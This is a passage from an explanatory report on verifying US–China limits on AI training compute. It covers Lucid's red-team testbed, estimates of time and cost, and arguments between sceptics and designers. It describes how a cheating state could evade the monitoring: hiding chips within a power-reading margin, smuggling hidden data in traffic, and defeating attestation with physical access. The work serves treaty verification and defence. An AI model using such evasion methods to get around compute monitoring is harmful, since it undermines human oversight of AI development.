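Lucid has set four targets. The system should estimate computing work from power use to within 10 percent, detect any unauthorized movement of the chips, and detect traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability that the attackers find. This last target would be easy to meet if the attackers were unskilled, because they would find little to fix.

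The 10 percent margin would be much too wide for a treaty if inspectors relied on power readings alone. In a data center with 100,000 chips, the margin could hide the work of 10,000. If each did 10¹⁵ calculations per second, they would reach 10²⁴ calculations, the strict treaty limit in Gloria Z's example, in about 28 hours. This is a worst case, because the cheater would have to use the whole margin and get past the other checks.

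Lucid's announcement reports no results. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the testbed as already operating, but gives no results either.

Even a complete success would leave most of the neutral facility untested. The first version depends on attestation, which researchers have defeated with cheap devices when they had physical access to a server's memory. The design has no air gap, no clusters that must agree, and no hostile state with its own computers inside. Lucid acknowledges that the system is not "a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also plans to build prototypes of the reruns for the red team to attack, which would come closer to what a neutral facility does.

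A more relevant test would use a room of three clusters holding invented secrets. One team would control the verifier's cluster and try to get a 256-bit key out of the room, while another would control the prover's cluster and try to get a false "pass" released. Even if a team failed in all 30 independent attempts, its chance of success could still be almost 10 percent per attempt.

### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

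The published estimates seem to differ widely, partly because they describe different things. Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with rules about data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests about a year for cruder measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize Plan A, estimate that its initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

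| Source | Figure | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | A few years | Verifying rules about data centers | Serious effort by states |
| Scher and Thiergart | Years of collaboration | A trusted data center for reruns | Both sides come to trust the hardware |
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 to 3 years | A separate security processor for existing AI hardware | A tamper-proof enclosure around it |
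| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | About 1 year | Memory wipes and reruns that hinder training | Rough measures are enough at first |
| Lucid Computing | 18 months | A pilot that a red team has attacked | 16 chips and a willing host |
| Cankaya | Weeks or months (a requirement) | Deploying the system | Existing parts and supply chains |
| Cankaya | Below 10 percent of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally below 1 percent (a requirement) | Adding verification to existing data centers | No new AI chips |
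| Rodriguez and Cox | Perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of each new data center's cost | Plan A's verification hardware | About 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that states can declare |

Cankaya's figures are requirements for a useful design, not forecasts. He chose them because new AI hardware takes years to arrive and because he expects governments and companies to reject an expensive system. His "weeks or months" would begin only after engineers had a working design.

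A design that has survived serious attacks will take longer. If one 18-month cycle of attacks exposed major flaws and the repaired design needed a second cycle, the rival states could not begin building with much confidence for three years. They could shorten this by preparing the site in the meantime or by accepting a less tested system. "A few years" therefore seems more realistic than months for a neutral facility, and would probably be optimistic if work started only after the states had signed an agreement.

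Cruder measures could fill some of the gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that frequent memory wipes would erase a model in training before the prover could copy it elsewhere. It also proposes rerunning outputs strictly enough that hidden data could take up less than 0.01 percent of the traffic's capacity. The paper's guess is that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that worked under such limits, if they could do so at all. Governments could use that year to finish something better. But the reruns also need computers that the verifier trusts and the prover will allow near its data, so part of the original problem remains.

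The hardware for the checking room would be cheap compared with the data center it monitors. At $30,000 per chip, a data center with 100,000 AI chips has $3 billion worth of chips, so Cankaya's limit would be $300 million and his ideal $30 million. Three racks at the $4 million price used earlier would cost $12 million. Destroying 300 chips per side in testing would add $18 million, bringing the total to his $30 million ideal. Construction, shielding and guards would add more, but several data centers could share one room.

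### Why the experts disagree

Much of the disagreement about how long a working facility would take depends on whether both states have to trust the same chips. More secure AI chips could take two to five years, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, and the states might still not trust them. Cankaya thinks even the processor that turns light from a fiber into bits would take years to secure well enough for one country's own agencies. His design avoids the wait by letting each side rely on its own equipment.

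This removes the slowest step but adds another slow one, because each side then needs domestically made security chips. He acknowledges that the small instructors that direct the faster machines may have to be custom programmable chips, which would be an exception to his use of ordinary parts. A state that already had a suitable chip could move quickly, but no state could design and manufacture one in months.

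The schedule also depends on how much leakage the parties will accept. Workers assemble and test the best power filters mostly by hand, in small numbers. Cankaya sees this as an obstacle to protecting huge server halls and wants cheaper filters that factories can mass-produce. The neutral facility has an advantage over the data centers it checks, because a room with three racks needs only a few filters and the hand-built kind would be enough. But its leakage limit is far stricter than theirs, and somebody would have to demonstrate that a complete room, with its doors, pipes and power supply, could meet it.

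Most of these estimates also assume that enough people will do the work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as still tiny and short of talent and money.

The roughly 40 participants at a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute thought that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. The joint paper by Shih, Song and colleagues is a start, but both rivals would need trained people to secure a facility together.

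Companies may pay for some of the research. Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights, which would also help the company detect tampering by its own staff. Companies have much less reason to pay for defenses against a rival state that has its own computers in the room.

### The case against, and the designers' replies

A sceptic could accept that every prototype described so far works and still expect the facility to fail. Nuclear laboratories spent three decades on much simpler devices without producing one that both sides accepted. Tests by hired attackers cannot show that the facility would withstand an intelligence service, which keeps its best methods secret. Cankaya himself thinks the published work on AI security and side channels is probably only a small part of what exists.

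AI has also made attackers stronger. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in early 2026 after reporting that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A red team without such models would give little assurance against a state that had them.

Designers reply that a covert attacker cannot risk being caught, and that public testing will remove many flaws before the system goes into use. These arguments reassure the verifier more than the prover, who cannot undo a theft. AI may also help defenders. At the AViD workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could eliminate vulnerabilities in software and hardware. Formal verification would be most useful for the small devices that control what leaves the room, since engineers can state exactly what those devices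 should do.

The political objection is harder to answer with engineering. The Berkeley participants disagreed about whether a thoroughly tested system would change leaders' decisions. Some thought it would, because the most common argument for racing is that a rival might cheat. Others thought governments currently see more to gain than to lose from faster AI development, and that verification alone would not change their minds.

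Amodo proposes building the tools now so that leaders have the option later. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, and it came into force two years after the experiment. The experiment worked as a trial because each rival used its own instruments on the other's territory. Lucid's testbed has a government-funded host, but no rival state is taking part.

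On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo. US funding could pay for larger pilots and more skilled attackers to test them. For a neutral facility, China would also have to send engineers, bring its own computers and test the facility's security by trying to break in.
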